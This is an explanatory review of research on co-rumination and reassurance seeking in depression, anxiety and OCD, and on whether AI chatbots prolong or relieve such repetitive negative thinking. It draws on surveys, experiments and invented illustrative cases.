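# AI chatbots and repetitive negative thinking: co-rumination, reassurance seeking and how to interrupt them

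## Repetitive negative thinking and why chatbots matter to it

Repetitive negative thinking is recurrent, hard-to-stop thinking about problems or bad experiences. Nearly everyone does some of it, but in depression, anxiety disorders and obsessive-compulsive disorder (OCD) it can take up much of the day. Other people can keep it going without meaning to, as when a friend goes over the same break-up every evening or a parent promises once more that the stove is off. Since ChatGPT appeared in late 2022, people have also taken such thoughts to AI chatbots, which reply at any hour and as often as the user asks.

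In an invented example, a man driving home in the rain feels a bump under one wheel. That night he describes it to a chatbot and asks whether he could have hit someone. The chatbot replies that a pothole is far more likely, and that a driver who hits a person would normally hear it and find damage. He feels better. Ten minutes later he writes that the radio was on and asks whether he would still have heard it. The chatbot answers that he almost certainly would have, and gives reasons. He goes out to look at the bumper, finds nothing, and comes back to ask whether a dent always shows in the dark.

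Suppose a man thinks he may have run someone over and asks a chatbot about it. The thought is an obsession, which is an unwanted thought, image or urge that keeps returning and causes distress. Checking the bumper is a compulsion, an act that a person feels driven to perform to relieve the distress or to prevent what he fears. Asking the chatbot again can also be a compulsion, as can replaying the drive in his head, street by street. He is worrying if he lies awake over what will happen when the police ring the doorbell, and ruminating if he spends the evening on why he is such a careless person and what that means for his life.

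Rumination is dwelling on distress, its causes and its meaning without moving to a decision or action. Most researchers define worry as "a chain of thoughts and images, negatively affect-laden and relatively uncontrollable", through which a person tries to mentally solve a problem whose outcome is uncertain. Rumination mostly concerns past or present distress and worry the future, but *Repetitive negative thinking as a transdiagnostic bridge between childhood trauma and depression*, a recent review, stresses how much the two overlap. In *Repetitive Negative Thinking as a Transdiagnostic Process*, Ehring and Watkins (2008) compared the worry of anxious patients with the rumination of depressed ones and found more similarities than differences. They argued that the process is the same across disorders and only the subject of the thoughts changes.

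*The Perseverative Thinking Questionnaire (PTQ)*, by Ehring, Zetsche and colleagues (2011), defines repetitive negative thinking without reference to what the thoughts are about. The thinking is repetitive, at least partly intrusive, and difficult to disengage from. The person also finds it unproductive, and it uses up mental capacity needed for other things. The questionnaire has three items for each of these five features, such as "I keep asking myself questions without finding an answer", each rated from 0 (never) to 4 (almost always). Patients with depression averaged about 38 points out of 60 and patients with anxiety disorders about 36. A group without a disorder, matched for age and gender, averaged 28. That is well above zero, and scores varied so widely within each group that many people without a disorder must have scored higher than many patients. A chatbot company therefore cannot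 treat repetitive negative thinking as a problem of a small diagnosed minority.

Repetitive negative thinking can add to distress as well as result from it. *Development and validation of experimental induction tasks for worry and rumination* reviews experiments in which researchers had people worry or ruminate and then found more distress in both self-reports and bodily measures. But Ehring and colleagues point out that some recurrent thinking is helpful, and that researchers have not agreed on what distinguishes it from the harmful kind.

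Stenzel, Keller and colleagues (2025), in *Efficacy of cognitive behavioral therapy in treating repetitive negative thinking*, pooled 55 randomised trials with 4,970 participants. Cognitive behavioural therapy (CBT), a family of structured treatments that work on thoughts and habits, lowered repetitive negative thinking by about two thirds of a standard deviation compared with control groups. Treatments that explicitly targeted the thinking had larger effects than general ones (0.99 against 0.56), although earlier meta-analyses had found no such advantage. In one of those earlier analyses, by Bell, Marx and colleagues, which covered young people, treatments that tried to change the process of thinking had a large effect (0.85), while treatments that tried to change the content of the negative thoughts had hardly any (0.13). We shouldn't assume this holds for adults talking to a chatbot, but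 if it does, a well-argued reply about potholes addresses the content of the thoughts when changing the process would help more.

### Co-rumination, reassurance and ordinary support

A conversation partner can prolong repetitive negative thinking in two ways. In co-rumination, which psychologists first described in friendships, the two repeatedly discuss a problem and the bad feelings around it at length, without moving towards a solution. In reassurance, one assures the other that a feared thing is not true or will not happen, but the doubt later comes back.

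The driver is seeking reassurance. A woman whose friend has left her out of a dinner might co-ruminate instead. She pastes the friend's messages into a chatbot and asks what they mean, and the chatbot offers four readings of a curt reply. The next evening she brings older messages, and she and the chatbot find a pattern. Co-rumination keeps adding material, such as causes, motives and earlier slights. Reassurance is meant to settle the matter, and it does so for a few minutes. A single conversation can include both, for instance when the woman breaks off the analysis to ask whether the friend still likes her.

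Most comforting talk is neither co-rumination nor reassurance seeking. In ordinary support, someone listens, treats the feeling as understandable and perhaps says that things will probably be all right, and then the conversation moves on. A little reassurance is a normal part of this. Problem solving may involve long discussion of something painful, but it leads to a decision or a next step, such as the woman writing to her friend or deciding to leave it. A single request for information changes what the person knows, so he has no need to ask again. The driver's first question was arguably such a request, but his third was not. A stranger who saw only the third message, with its sensible question about dents and darkness, could not tell, because the repetition is visible only across the sequence of messages.

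### General-purpose chatbots and therapy programs

General-purpose chatbots such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini run on large language models, which learn from vast amounts of text to continue a passage plausibly and which developers then train further to give helpful replies. A user can discuss a tax form and a divorce in the same chat, with no clinician's assessment beforehand and no treatment plan to set a goal for the conversation. Dorit Hadar Shoval, an Israeli psychologist who studies this use, points out that such tools are instantly available and do not judge, but were not created to do the work of mental health professionals.

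A therapy program is built around a condition or a kind of distress and a method for treating it. One example is Kai, a conversational program for psychological support. According to EurekAlert!, a site for research press releases, Kai has a human support team around the clock, and signs of acute distress trigger an alert so that a person can step in. *Efficacy of a Conversational AI Agent for Psychiatric Symptoms* (2026) reports a randomised trial in which university students with psychological distress who used Kai improved in anxiety, depression and well-being. The trial is good evidence for Kai but weak evidence for ChatGPT, which lacks Kai's therapeutic design and support team.

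Yet most people who use chatbots for mental health use general-purpose ones. In Britain, 66% of these users had done so and 29% had used dedicated platforms such as Wysa or Woebot, according to Mental Health UK's *Over one in three using AI Chatbots for mental health support*. Their most common reason was ease of access (41%). About a quarter cited long waiting times for care, and a similar share cited discomfort about discussing mental health with friends or family. *I've talked to ChatGPT about my issues last night* (Jung, Lee and colleagues, 2025) found similar motives in Reddit posts from the first year after ChatGPT's release. Posters liked that help was always available and that the chatbot didn't judge them or get exhausted. Some also worried that it agreed with everything.

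### How many people turn to chatbots for emotional support

In *AI-Mediated Mental Health Support*, Hadar Shoval, Refoua and colleagues (2026) surveyed 584 adult users of generative AI. Of these, 29.3% had used it for emotional support or advice on coping, as had 47.0% of those in severe distress. Gawel (2026) reported the survey on the medical news site Healio on 16 November 2026, in *One-third of users employ AI for mental health support*.

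*Каждый третий пользователь обращается к ИИ за психологической помощью* (NEWSru.co.il, 2026) describes a November 2025 survey of Israeli online panel members aged 18 to 70, all of whom had used ChatGPT, Gemini or a similar tool at least once in the previous year. The "third" in the headline is therefore a third of users, not of the population. One conversation was enough to count, so the 29.3% includes people who tried it once as well as people who write every day.

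Hadar Shoval and colleagues also found that distress predicted chatbot use better than anything else they measured. Attachment anxiety, roughly a fear that others will leave or do not care enough, seemed to matter too, but most of its effect disappeared once the researchers accounted for distress. People who tend to avoid closeness used chatbots for support less, even when they were in need.

Figures for a whole population are lower. In the Pew Research Center's *Americans and AI 2026* (Gottfried, Bishop and colleagues, 2026), one in ten of the 5,119 US adults surveyed in February 2026 reported using chatbots for emotional support or advice. By comparison, 42% used them to search for information and 4% for companionship (Pew Research Center, *Search and work are the most common uses for chatbots*). *Americans are increasingly using AI bots* (Guskin and Schreier, 2026) reports that 49% of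 adults had used a chatbot, up from 33% in 2024, so about one in five users had sought emotional support or advice from one, which is not far from the Israeli result. The share of all adults who did so falls with age, from 20% of those under 30 to 13% of those aged 30 to 49, 4% of those aged 50 to 64 and 2% of those aged 65 and over (Pew Research Center, *1 in 5 adults under 30 say they get emotional support*).

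A survey of 19,000 adults in 18 countries by the insurer AXA and the polling firm Ipsos found a much higher figure, with more than six in ten seeking mental health advice through AI (reported by Euronews, 2026). This and Pew's tenth probably describe different behaviour, because "mental health advice" can include a factual question about sleep or medication, which few people would call emotional support. The surveys also cover different countries. Pew's figure is safer for this subject, at least for the United States.

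Even that figure does not count people caught in a loop. *AI Is Changing How People Seek Mental Health Support* (Ueda-Ballmer, 2026) comes closest. It found that about one in three young adults in the study had discussed mental health problems with AI. Most did so occasionally, but about 6% of respondents were heavy users who regularly spent hours at it. That 6% could be too high, because people can talk for hours without ruminating, or too low, because someone seeking reassurance may need only thirty seconds at a time, forty times a day.

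### Delusions and suicidal crises

Much of the public alarm about chatbots and mental health concerns dangers other than repetitive negative thinking. *The AI Chatbots That Tech Companies Are Aggressively Pushing to Billions* (Harrison Dupré, 2026), for example, covers a paper that links extensive chatbot use to psychological harm and suicide. In some of the best-known cases, a user develops a delusion, such as that he has made a world-changing discovery or that someone is following him, and the chatbot agrees.

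Unlike someone with a delusion, the driver would readily concede that he almost certainly did not kill anyone, but he cannot stop thinking about it. *The lifeworld of people who ruminate*, a study based on patients' own experience, similarly distinguishes delusions, which are defined by their content, from rumination, which is marked by repetition. Patients find their ruminative thoughts irritating and unnecessary. This distinction affects how a chatbot should respond, because a person who already knows that his fear is excessive gains little from having the facts corrected again.

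The distinction is less clear in practice. People who are ruminating often believe they are gaining deeper insight into their problems, as the same study notes, and some people with OCD are convinced of their fears. Rumination is also strongly associated with suicidal behaviour and self-injury. *Help-Seeking in the Age of AI* (Ueda, Birnbaum and colleagues, 2026), a survey of US adults, found that people with suicidal thoughts had about 2.4 times the odds of being heavy AI users. A suicidal crisis calls for immediate human help, so designers who make a chatbot withhold reassurance have to make sure it still responds to someone in danger.

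### Prolonging, relieving or attracting

The evidence needs to show whether chatbots prolong repetitive negative thinking, relieve it, or simply attract people who already engage in it. The usage surveys are consistent with all three. Ueda and colleagues found that people with moderate to severe symptoms of depression or anxiety had 1.7 times the odds of using AI for mental health support, and Hadar Shoval and colleagues found that distress was the main predictor of use. This pattern would appear if chatbots attracted people who were already distressed. It would also appear if chatbots made their users worse, because a survey that questions people once cannot show which came first. It would appear even if chatbots helped, provided enough distressed people kept starting to use them.

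Asking users whether they feel helped does not reveal much more about whether a chatbot is ending the loop or feeding it, because one would expect relief right after an answer in either case. Two thirds of those in the Mental Health UK survey found chatbots beneficial, and the driver would have agreed after every reply. One Reddit user in *Health-Related Generative AI Use Alongside and Beyond Professional Care* described short-term relief while the underlying uncertainty remained.

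Whether a chatbot relieves or prolongs repetitive thinking shows only later. If it relieves the thinking, the question should return less often over the following days and be easier to drop. If it prolongs the thinking, the question should return sooner, or in more variants, than it does for similar people who had no chatbot or whose chatbot replied differently. To rule out the possibility that people prone to repetitive thinking are simply drawn to chatbots, researchers would have to assign people to these groups at random. They would also need to measure reassurance seeking and co-rumination separately, since a chatbot could well worsen one without affecting the other.

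## How going over a problem together can prolong distress

Amanda Rose, a psychologist at the University of Missouri, introduced the term "co-rumination" in *Co–Rumination in the Friendships of Girls and Boys* (2002). Friendship researchers had found that people grow close by telling each other personal things, while researchers on coping had found that dwelling on negative topics leads to emotional difficulties. Friends who keep talking over their problems do both, so Rose expected them to have closer friendships and more distress. She tested this with 608 pupils in grades 3, 5, 7 and 9, roughly 8 to 15 years old.

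Her questionnaire has 27 statements about how a child talks with a best friend. They cover five habits listed in *Problem Talk in Adolescence*: talking about problems at length, rehashing them, speculating about them, encouraging each other to continue, and dwelling on negative feelings. Malamut and Andrews (2026), in *Identifying Problem-Talk and Co-rumination in Adolescents' Social Networks*, use similar statements, for instance that the friends keep talking about a problem "even after we both know all of the details about what happened". The child rates each statement from 1 (not at all true) to 5 (really true). A high score describes a habit the two friends share, but it doesn't show which of them drives it or whether their conversations ever end in a decision.

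Rose found that girls co-ruminated more than boys. According to the summary in *Rumination in Interpersonal Relationships* (Calmes and Roberts, 2008), this helped to account for both girls' greater distress and their greater satisfaction with their friendships. Under what psychologists now call the trade-off hypothesis, co-rumination brings friends closer but also makes them more depressed or anxious. Rose's figures alone can't establish this, because unhappy children may have more problems to discuss and close friends may be more willing to discuss them.

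### The trade-off in later studies

*The Relationship between Co‐rumination and Internalizing Problems* (2016), a meta-analysis, found a small to moderate association between co-rumination and symptoms of depression and anxiety, with no significant difference by age or gender. Badawi and Ingram (2025) concluded in their systematic review, *Co-rumination and depression*, that co-rumination probably adds to the risk of depression in three ways: it can create new stressful events, shape how parents and children interact, and pass depression from one friend to the other. They want other researchers to replicate these findings before anyone relies on them.

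Studies that follow young people over time mostly support Rose's findings. According to *Problem Talk in Adolescence*, those who co-ruminate more have more symptoms later, and their friendships grow closer. One exception is *Co-rumination buffers the link between social anxiety and depressive symptoms* (Van Zalk and Tillfors, 2017), which followed 526 adolescents at three points in time. Among the more socially anxious, social anxiety was less likely to lead to depressive symptoms if they co-ruminated with online friends. For a teenager who finds it hard to talk to anyone, having someone to talk to may matter more than how the conversation goes. *Talking Together, Thinking Alone* (2018), a study of 360 young people, suggests that co-rumination doesn't always bring friends closer, since it was linked to negative qualities in the friendship as well as to more rumination.

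Malamut and Andrews came closest to separating talking about problems from co-ruminating. They asked 579 Finnish pupils which classmates they discussed problems with, and how they talked with each one. Pupils who discussed problems with more classmates had closer and more satisfying friendships and, if anything, fewer symptoms of depression and anxiety. Those who co-ruminated with these classmates also had closer friendships, but more symptoms. Van der Mey-Baijens, Vuijk and colleagues (2025), in *Co-Rumination as a Moderator Between Best-Friend Support and Adolescent Psychological Distress*, similarly found that when adolescents co-ruminated a lot, more support from a best friend was associated with more stress. The effect was small (standardised coefficient 0.10).

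Adults show a milder version of the pattern. *Investigating links between co-rumination and personality, social functioning, and emotional well-being* (Denson, Moulds and Grisham, 2026) surveyed 495 British adults aged 18 to 87. Those who co-ruminated more were less lonely and happier with their relationships. They were also more anxious, but not more depressed, and most of the effects were small. *Intrapersonal and Interpersonal Processes Associated with Co-Reflection and Co-Brooding* (Balderas, 2021) studied American students during the Covid-19 pandemic and found no link between depressive symptoms and either brooding with friends or trying to work out with them what to do.

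On this evidence, co-rumination probably makes young people slightly more depressed and anxious on average, though the evidence is weaker for adults. People also vary around that average. Van der Mey-Baijens and colleagues cite a study that identified two groups of heavy co-ruminators who both had plenty of support, but one group had many depressive symptoms and the other had few.

### How the conversation keeps distress going

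Suppose the woman whose friend left her out of a dinner tells a colleague about it instead of a chatbot. She has to recall what happened to describe it, and if she interprets it as she did before, the same feeling comes back. In *Beyond the Myth of Venting*, Nils and Rimé (2012) give this as the reason putting an emotion into words does not make it go away, although most people believe it does.

The colleague asks whether the friend has done this sort of thing before. The question is kind, but it prompts her to look for other slights, and she finds two. He agrees that the friend seems to be pulling away, so her suspicion is now an opinion they share. He says how hurt she must be, and her attention returns to the hurt. By the end of the evening they have several explanations for the friend's coldness, but neither has asked whether she should ring the friend.

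Nils and Rimé describe three kinds of thought that make an upsetting memory keep returning: a goal that the event blocked, an expectation that it contradicted, and the person's first interpretation of it. The conversation with the colleague changes none of them. She still wants the friendship, she still thinks friends invite each other to dinner, and she is surer than before that this one has dropped her. Talking makes her feel better, but according to Nils and Rimé the relief lasts only hours before the memory returns and she wants to talk again.

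When two friends usually talk this way, their problems come to seem larger and unsolvable, according to *Effectiveness of a blended school-based mindfulness program for the prevention of co-rumination*, a report on a trial with Dutch schoolgirls. Bad feelings increase most when neither friend tries to shift to distraction or problem solving. The colleague's questions and sympathy would have done little harm, and perhaps some good, if the two had gone on to decide something.

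Co-rumination also seems to be connected with brooding alone. In *The daily relations of co-rumination and perseverative cognition*, young adults reported on their thoughts and conversations for ten days. On days when they dwelt on things by themselves more than usual, they also co-ruminated more. Brooding may lead people to talk to their friends, or the conversations may start the brooding, and we can't tell which from a diary study of this kind.

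### Experiments with pairs of friends

To find out whether co-rumination causes distress, researchers have to assign some people to do it. Tudder, Wilkinson and colleagues did this with 172 pairs of close friends, most of them female students, in *The Intrapersonal and Interpersonal Consequences of a New Experimental Manipulation of Co-Rumination* (2023). In a laboratory, one friend in each pair talked for eight minutes about the most stressful problem in their life. The researchers told 90 pairs to stay on the topic, go over the problem several times, speculate about its causes and consequences, and discuss the negative emotions in depth. The other 82 pairs talked as they normally would.

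The co-ruminating pairs found the conversation more stressful and upsetting (an average of 2.6 on a seven-point scale, against 1.9) and ruminated slightly more during it (3.4 against 3.1). They also felt slightly better understood and cared for (6.4 against 6.2), but only the listeners showed this gain. The friends with the problem felt very well understood whichever way they talked. Women who described a problem while co-ruminating also showed a larger rise in blood vessel resistance, which the researchers interpret as a sign of feeling unable to cope with a demand.

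This is good evidence that co-rumination is unpleasant at the time, but it does not show that co-rumination causes depression, because the measurements stopped when the session ended. The women who described a problem reported as much rumination when they talked naturally as when they followed the instructions.

Tudder and colleagues did not ask any pairs to solve the problem or to talk about something else. Egan and Smith (2020), in *Rumination Versus Distraction*, partly tested distraction with 135 pairs of friends. After both friends had watched a sad film, one spent eight minutes alone with prompts that either focused on their own feelings or distracted from them, for example by asking them to picture the torch on the Statue of Liberty. The friends then talked. Neither mood nor rumination differed between the two conditions, but the prompts had failed to affect mood before the conversation,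 so the experiment couldn't show whether distraction helps friends. Distraction does seem to help people who are alone. The University of Maine's *Distraction From Negative Feelings Linked to Improved Problem Solving* describes an experiment in which 51 people watched a sad film clip. Those who distracted themselves straight afterwards were better able to pursue solutions than those who ruminated.

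*Co-rumination and co-problem solving in the daily lives of adolescents* draws on three weeks of reports from 60 young people, 29 of them with major depression, about their conversations with friends and parents after something bad had happened. Tudder and colleagues cite this study to support the view that co-rumination gets in the way of problem solving.

### Comfort and reframing

The experimental evidence on what a listener should say is better. Nils and Rimé had 89 young people watch a nine-and-a-half-minute film about child prostitution, cruelty to animals and Nazi concentration camps. Each then discussed it for five to ten minutes with a friend, partner or sibling who had secret instructions on how to respond. Some listeners showed sympathy and understanding, and others stayed emotionally neutral. Half of each group also offered a more hopeful way to look at the film, for example by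 saying that such footage had led to stricter laws and the closing of the livestock markets.

Straight after the conversation, participants with a sympathetic listener were more upset by the film than those with a neutral one (7.0 against 6.2 out of 10), though they felt closer to the listener and less lonely. Participants who had heard the hopeful view were less upset than those who hadn't (6.2 against 7.1). Two days later, 81 of the 89 participants came back and watched the film again. By then the effects of sympathy on upset, closeness and loneliness had disappeared, but those who had heard the hopeful view were still less upset (5.7 against 7.1).

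Participants did not seem to notice which kind of reply had helped. Two days later, those who had a sympathetic listener tended to rate the conversation as more beneficial (4.5 against 4.0 out of 7, just short of statistical significance), while reframing made no difference to the ratings. A company that trained a chatbot on such ratings would teach it to comfort people, and would not find out from them that reframing works better.

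Listeners still have good reason to offer sympathy along with reframing. The two worked independently, so a listener who offered both could make someone feel less alone that day and less upset two days later. The reframing instructions even told listeners to begin with validation, by insisting that the participant's feelings were normal and legitimate. Nils and Rimé also point out that people who have just had an upsetting experience mostly want support from others and are rarely ready to see the experience differently. A listener may therefore have to wait before reframing.

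Reframing also helped in two other experiments. Nils and Rimé describe a 2004 study by Lepore and colleagues in which people watched a distressing film and then talked to a stranger working for the researchers. Those whose listener challenged their view of the film recovered better than people who hadn't talked at all. Those whose listener validated their view, and those who talked alone, did not recover better than people who hadn't talked. *When chatting about negative experiences helps-and when it hurts* (2019) studied conversations over computer chat. Some participants were prompted to look at their own bad experience from a broader perspective, and others to recount its emotional details. The first group felt less bad afterwards and had a stronger sense of closure. They also used "you" more often to mean people in general, as in "you cannot always get what you want".

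Watching a film about strangers is different from losing a friend, and each of these studies covered only a single conversation. Nils and Rimé also gave their listeners true and encouraging facts to offer, which the woman's colleague doesn't have, and the friend may really have dropped her.

### Whether co-rumination is always harmful

Some of the researchers who produced the evidence of harm now think the trade-off is too simple. Brett Peters, who worked on the 172-pair experiment, also co-wrote *It takes two to co-ruminate* (DiGiovanni, Peters and colleagues, 2025), which found benefits. The researchers recorded 85 pairs of college friends, mostly white women, talking for eight minutes about one friend's problem. Each friend then watched the recording and rated how much he or she had been dwelling on the problem during each 30-second interval. Earlier researchers had often given each pair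 a single score, but separate ratings let DiGiovanni and colleagues distinguish joint dwelling from one-sided dwelling.

The more time both friends spent stuck dwelling heavily on the problem, the more responsive they found each other and the more solved they both thought the problem was. The friend with the problem also found the listener more supportive. There were fewer benefits when only the friend with the problem was stuck. That friend still thought the problem was more solved, but the listener did not.

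These results suggest that dwelling on a problem together is not always bad. However, they are impressions formed soon after the conversation, and such impressions may be unreliable. Participants in Nils and Rimé's experiment valued comfort that had no lasting effect on their distress. The researchers also let the pairs talk as they liked, so the dwelling may not have produced the benefits. Friends who already understand each other well may be more likely to both engage deeply.

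*Reconceptualizing co-rumination* (2026), a theoretical paper in *Psychological Review*, treats co-rumination as a way of managing emotions with another person's help. On this view, its effects should depend on what people discuss, what they want from the conversation and whom they talk to. Most earlier research looked at adolescents discussing one friend's personal troubles, but people also go over problems they share. In a chapter of a doctoral dissertation, DiGiovanni studied people around the 2024 US presidential election and found that they took more political action when they co-ruminated more than usual about social and political issues.

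Part of this disagreement is about what "co-rumination" means. If co-rumination by definition makes no progress towards a solution, then talk that leads someone to campaign or vote isn't co-rumination. But Rose's questionnaire measures how much friends go over their problems, so a pair who always reach a decision can still get a high score. That may be why studies find some heavy co-ruminators who are doing well. Peters has argued that researchers should also reconsider what counts as harm, and he has a point about the 172-pair experiment, because an upsetting conversation can be worth having. His argument is harder to apply to the young people whose symptoms increased over months.

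### How far the comparison with chatbots holds

Like the colleague, a chatbot can ask whether the friend has behaved like this before, agree that she seems to be pulling away, acknowledge the user's hurt and finish with another question. Studies would have to measure how often current models agree with a user's interpretation and how often they offer a different one.

A chatbot has no troubles of its own to confide, and it and the user are not friends in the sense that Rose had in mind. Many of the statements in the questionnaires are about what happens when "one of us" has a problem, and with a chatbot that is always the user. "Co-rumination" is therefore a poor description of the relationship, but it describes the conversation well enough to be worth keeping, as long as nobody assumes that the closeness of a friendship comes with it.

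The findings most likely to apply to chatbots are those about what happens in the mind of the person with the problem. Recalling a slight and interpreting it in the same way should hurt whether a friend or a chatbot asked about it. The effect of reframing probably applies too, since it appeared with close friends, with strangers and when people typed, so it does not seem to require friendship or a voice.

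The social benefits are less certain. In the experiment by Tudder and colleagues, the listeners gained from co-rumination, but a chatbot listener has nothing to gain. In the study by DiGiovanni and colleagues, the benefits were broadest when both friends were absorbed in the problem. A chatbot that writes five paragraphs about a curt text message may look absorbed, but nobody knows whether that is enough for the user to feel the same support. A user who does feel it may leave each conversation thinking the problem is nearly solved, and come back the next day. Without that support, she may get the distress of co-rumination but not the friendship that normally compensates for it.

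When friends talk over a problem, the listener can become distressed as if it were her own, and depression can spread between them. A chatbot has no mood to lower, so taking the problem to one spares a friend this harm. But a friend also has news and troubles of her own, and the conversation moves on when she brings them up. Even when it stays on the problem, she may know relevant facts that the user left out.

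A chatbot has only her account, so any suggestion that the table was small is a guess. Four guesses about a curt reply give her four more things to think about. Reframing helped in the experiments because people came to see the event differently, and a list of possible interpretations may not achieve that. The driver already knows the harmless explanation, so repeating it offers only reassurance.

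## How reassurance keeps doubt alive

People with OCD often keep asking a question after someone has answered it. In *An Experimental Investigation of Factors Involved in Excessive Reassurance Seeking*, Parrish and Radomsky quote a patient who was running late for lunch and had no time to check everything at home as usual. The patient asked a boyfriend whether the stove was off, didn't quite trust his "yeah", and kept asking all evening. Three years later, he had to answer every time with "I saw it; I heard it; I know it; and I promise". This reply is more emphatic, but the patient can hardly still be asking for lack of information.

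*Dynamics of Reassurance-Seeking in Human–LLM Interaction* (Wang, 2026), a bachelor's thesis at Leiden University, describes the process as a cycle. A person notices a possible threat, feels doubt and distress, asks someone about it and feels relieved. Then the certainty fades, the distress returns and the person asks again. The driver's cycle began with the bump and started again when he remembered the radio.

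In *Why Do People with OCD and Health Anxiety Seek Reassurance Excessively?*, Halldorsson and Salkovskis (2017) interviewed ten patients with OCD and ten with health anxiety, a persistent fear of serious illness. Both groups consistently said that the benefit of reassurance was short-lived. One woman said she felt relieved when a doctor gave her good news, but would think of something else she should have asked as soon as she left the consulting room.

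### Why relief leads to more asking

Psychologists explain the asking partly by negative reinforcement, in which a behaviour becomes more likely because it removes something unpleasant. The driver's fear drops within seconds of the chatbot's reply, so he is more likely to ask the next time he feels afraid. The doubt returns later, too late to discourage the asking. *Why do people seek reassurance*, an earlier paper by Parrish and Radomsky, adds that reassurance can also make people feel less responsible. If someone else has said the stove is off, a fire would no longer be entirely the patient's fault.

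Negative reinforcement explains reassurance seeking better in some patients than in others. All ten OCD patients told Halldorsson and Salkovskis that reassurance usually made them feel better. Only five of the ten patients with health anxiety said the same, although eight of the ten sought reassurance every day. Occasional relief may be enough to keep them asking. Parrish and Radomsky suggest that a believable answer now and then can maintain the habit for a long time.

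Relief also affects what people learn about the threat. In 1991 Paul Salkovskis, a British clinical psychologist, argued that safety behaviours keep anxiety going because they prevent people from finding out that their fears are wrong. If the driver asks, calms down and hears nothing from the police, he may conclude that the answer got him through the night. Wang applies this argument to reassurance. On that view, the driver doesn't learn that he would have been all right without asking, or that he already knew enough to cope.

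Some people also find small doubts much harder to bear than others do. The driver might put the chance that he hit someone at one in a thousand, a doubt most people would soon forget. Someone with a strong intolerance of uncertainty finds even that chance threatening, and no honest answer can remove it, because nobody else was in the car. Parrish and Radomsky expect such people to take vague answers as signs of danger and to accept only clear, precise ones. Six of the ten OCD patients in the interviews said they needed certainty, but certainty did not seem to matter to the patients with health anxiety.

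### How exposure and response prevention works

In exposure and response prevention (ERP), a patient deliberately faces something that triggers the obsession and then does not perform the compulsion. A driver who fears having hit someone might take a road full of potholes after dark, go home without looking at the bumper and ask nobody about it. According to *The Patient–AI Relationship in Obsessive–Compulsive and Related Disorders* (Zaboski, Sugino and King, 2026), ERP has the most evidence of any psychological treatment for OCD, and meta-analyses find large effects on symptoms.

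Researchers used to explain exposure mainly by habituation, the gradual fading of fear in someone who stays in the feared situation. Many now favour inhibitory learning. On this theory, the driver keeps the connection between a bump and a dead pedestrian but learns a competing one, between a bump and nothing terrible happening, which suppresses the first. He learns it when he expects something bad and it does not happen.

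He therefore has to wait long enough to see that his prediction was wrong. If he expects to be awake all night unless someone tells him he is innocent, and he asks after two minutes, he never finds out whether he would have slept. Zaboski and colleagues argue that reassurance can weaken the learning by ending the uncertainty too early.

Some fears can't be tested. The driver can check "The police will come by Friday" by waiting until Friday has passed, but nothing can disprove "I may have killed someone and will never know". With a fear like that, it makes more sense to test what he believes about the doubt itself, for example that he can't work or sleep until somebody settles it.

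### One doubt, answered and unanswered

Suppose the driver feels similar bumps on two evenings and rates his fear from 0 (none) to 100 (the worst he can imagine). On the first evening, he asks the chatbot each time the doubt becomes hard to bear. Before the second, he agrees with a therapist not to ask, look at the car or replay the drive in his head. The ratings below are made up for illustration.

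| Time | First evening, before each answer | First evening, after each answer | Second evening, no answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 9.00 pm | 80 | 30 | 80 |
| 9.10 pm | 70 | 35 | 85 |
| 9.30 pm | 75 | 40 | 75 |
| 10.00 pm | 75 | 45 | 60 |
| 11.00 pm | 75 | 50 | 40 |

At ten past nine on the first evening, an answer has just lowered the driver's fear from 70 to 35, whereas on the second evening, without an answer, it has risen to 85. By eleven, his fear is at 75 on the first evening, when he is about to ask for the fifth time, but at 40 on the second. The five answers lower his fear by 50, 35, 35, 30 and 25 points, so measuring only the change after each reply would make all five look successful. But the doubt keeps coming back almost as strong as before, and the later answers help less.

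On the second evening he can also learn that his fear falls without an answer. Suppose he was 90% sure it would stay at 80 or more until morning. By half past nine it has dropped to 75, so he was wrong. He may have believed the same thing on the first evening, but he never went long enough without an answer to test it. After another bump a week later, his fear might start at 80 if he had always asked, and at 65 if he had once gone without an answer.

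Inhibitory learning doesn't require his fear to fall this neatly. Even if it had still been 75 at eleven o'clock, he would have learned that he could go two hours without an answer.

### What happens after an answer or a refusal

The first evening goes badly because the doubt returns, which doesn't happen for everyone. *Reassuringly Calm?* (2015), by Salkovskis and Kobori, compared how people felt after seeking reassurance. According to the summary in Simply Psychology's *Checking OCD*, 153 people with OCD and 50 with panic disorder reported relief at first, but then their discomfort and the urge to ask again returned. The 52 people without a disorder reported no significant return, so an answer seems to have resolved their doubt. However, all the participants were recalling past episodes and may have remembered the sequence as tidier than it was.

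Salkovskis and Kobori call reassurance a quick fix for people with OCD and, without treatment, the only one. They do not conclude that relatives should simply stop giving it, and they warn that telling people reassurance will make their anxiety worse could harm patients and their families. According to Halldorsson and Salkovskis, the OCD patients in that study felt better when they got reassurance than when they didn't, even though the benefit faded.

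The driver in the worked example ends the evening better off without an answer, but he had agreed not to ask, and he also gave up checking and replaying the drive. A patient whose mother suddenly refuses to answer hasn't agreed to go without reassurance. In the interviews, patients said their fears grew when they couldn't get reassurance, and those with OCD also described anger and a sense of abandonment. Most said they kept asking until they got an answer or tried someone else. Halldorsson and Salkovskis compare withholding reassurance to turning off the water for someone who washes compulsively. Refusal alone may therefore cause the distress of ERP without the learning.

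The effect of reassurance also depends on how clear the answer is. Parrish and Radomsky asked 176 students to imagine situations such as leaving home unsure whether they had put out the candles, and then asking someone about it. Some students read a clear reply, in which the other person remembered seeing them blow out the candles. Others read a vague reply, which said they might have done so and everything was probably fine. The clear replies immediately lowered anxiety and the urges to check and to ask again, but the vague ones did not. The difference was larger when the imagined danger was greater.

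A clear answer brings more relief than a vague one. Through negative reinforcement, it should also do more to strengthen the habit of asking, but the experiment couldn't test this because it measured only the immediate effect. It also had no group that received no reply, so the vague answers may have been unhelpful rather than harmful.

### What makes people ask

Experiments have shown more clearly what prompts people to seek reassurance. Leonhart (2016), in *Responsibility and Reassurance Seeking*, had 78 students wash cups that an experimenter had just dipped into a dirty-looking bin. Each student worked with a partner who was secretly on the research team. Half signed a contract making them completely responsible for any harm from using the cups, and the other half signed one freeing them of all responsibility. Afterwards, each student could discuss the washing with the partner, having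 been told that someone in the room would have to drink from a cup.

Students who bore the responsibility had a stronger urge to seek reassurance (54 versus 33 out of 100), and their partners counted more attempts to get it (3.7 versus 1.7 on average). Independent listeners heard more indirect attempts, such as remarks that invite agreement, but not more open questions. The students themselves did not report significantly more reassurance seeking. Some said they had held back to avoid seeming anxious or appearing to accuse a stranger of careless washing.

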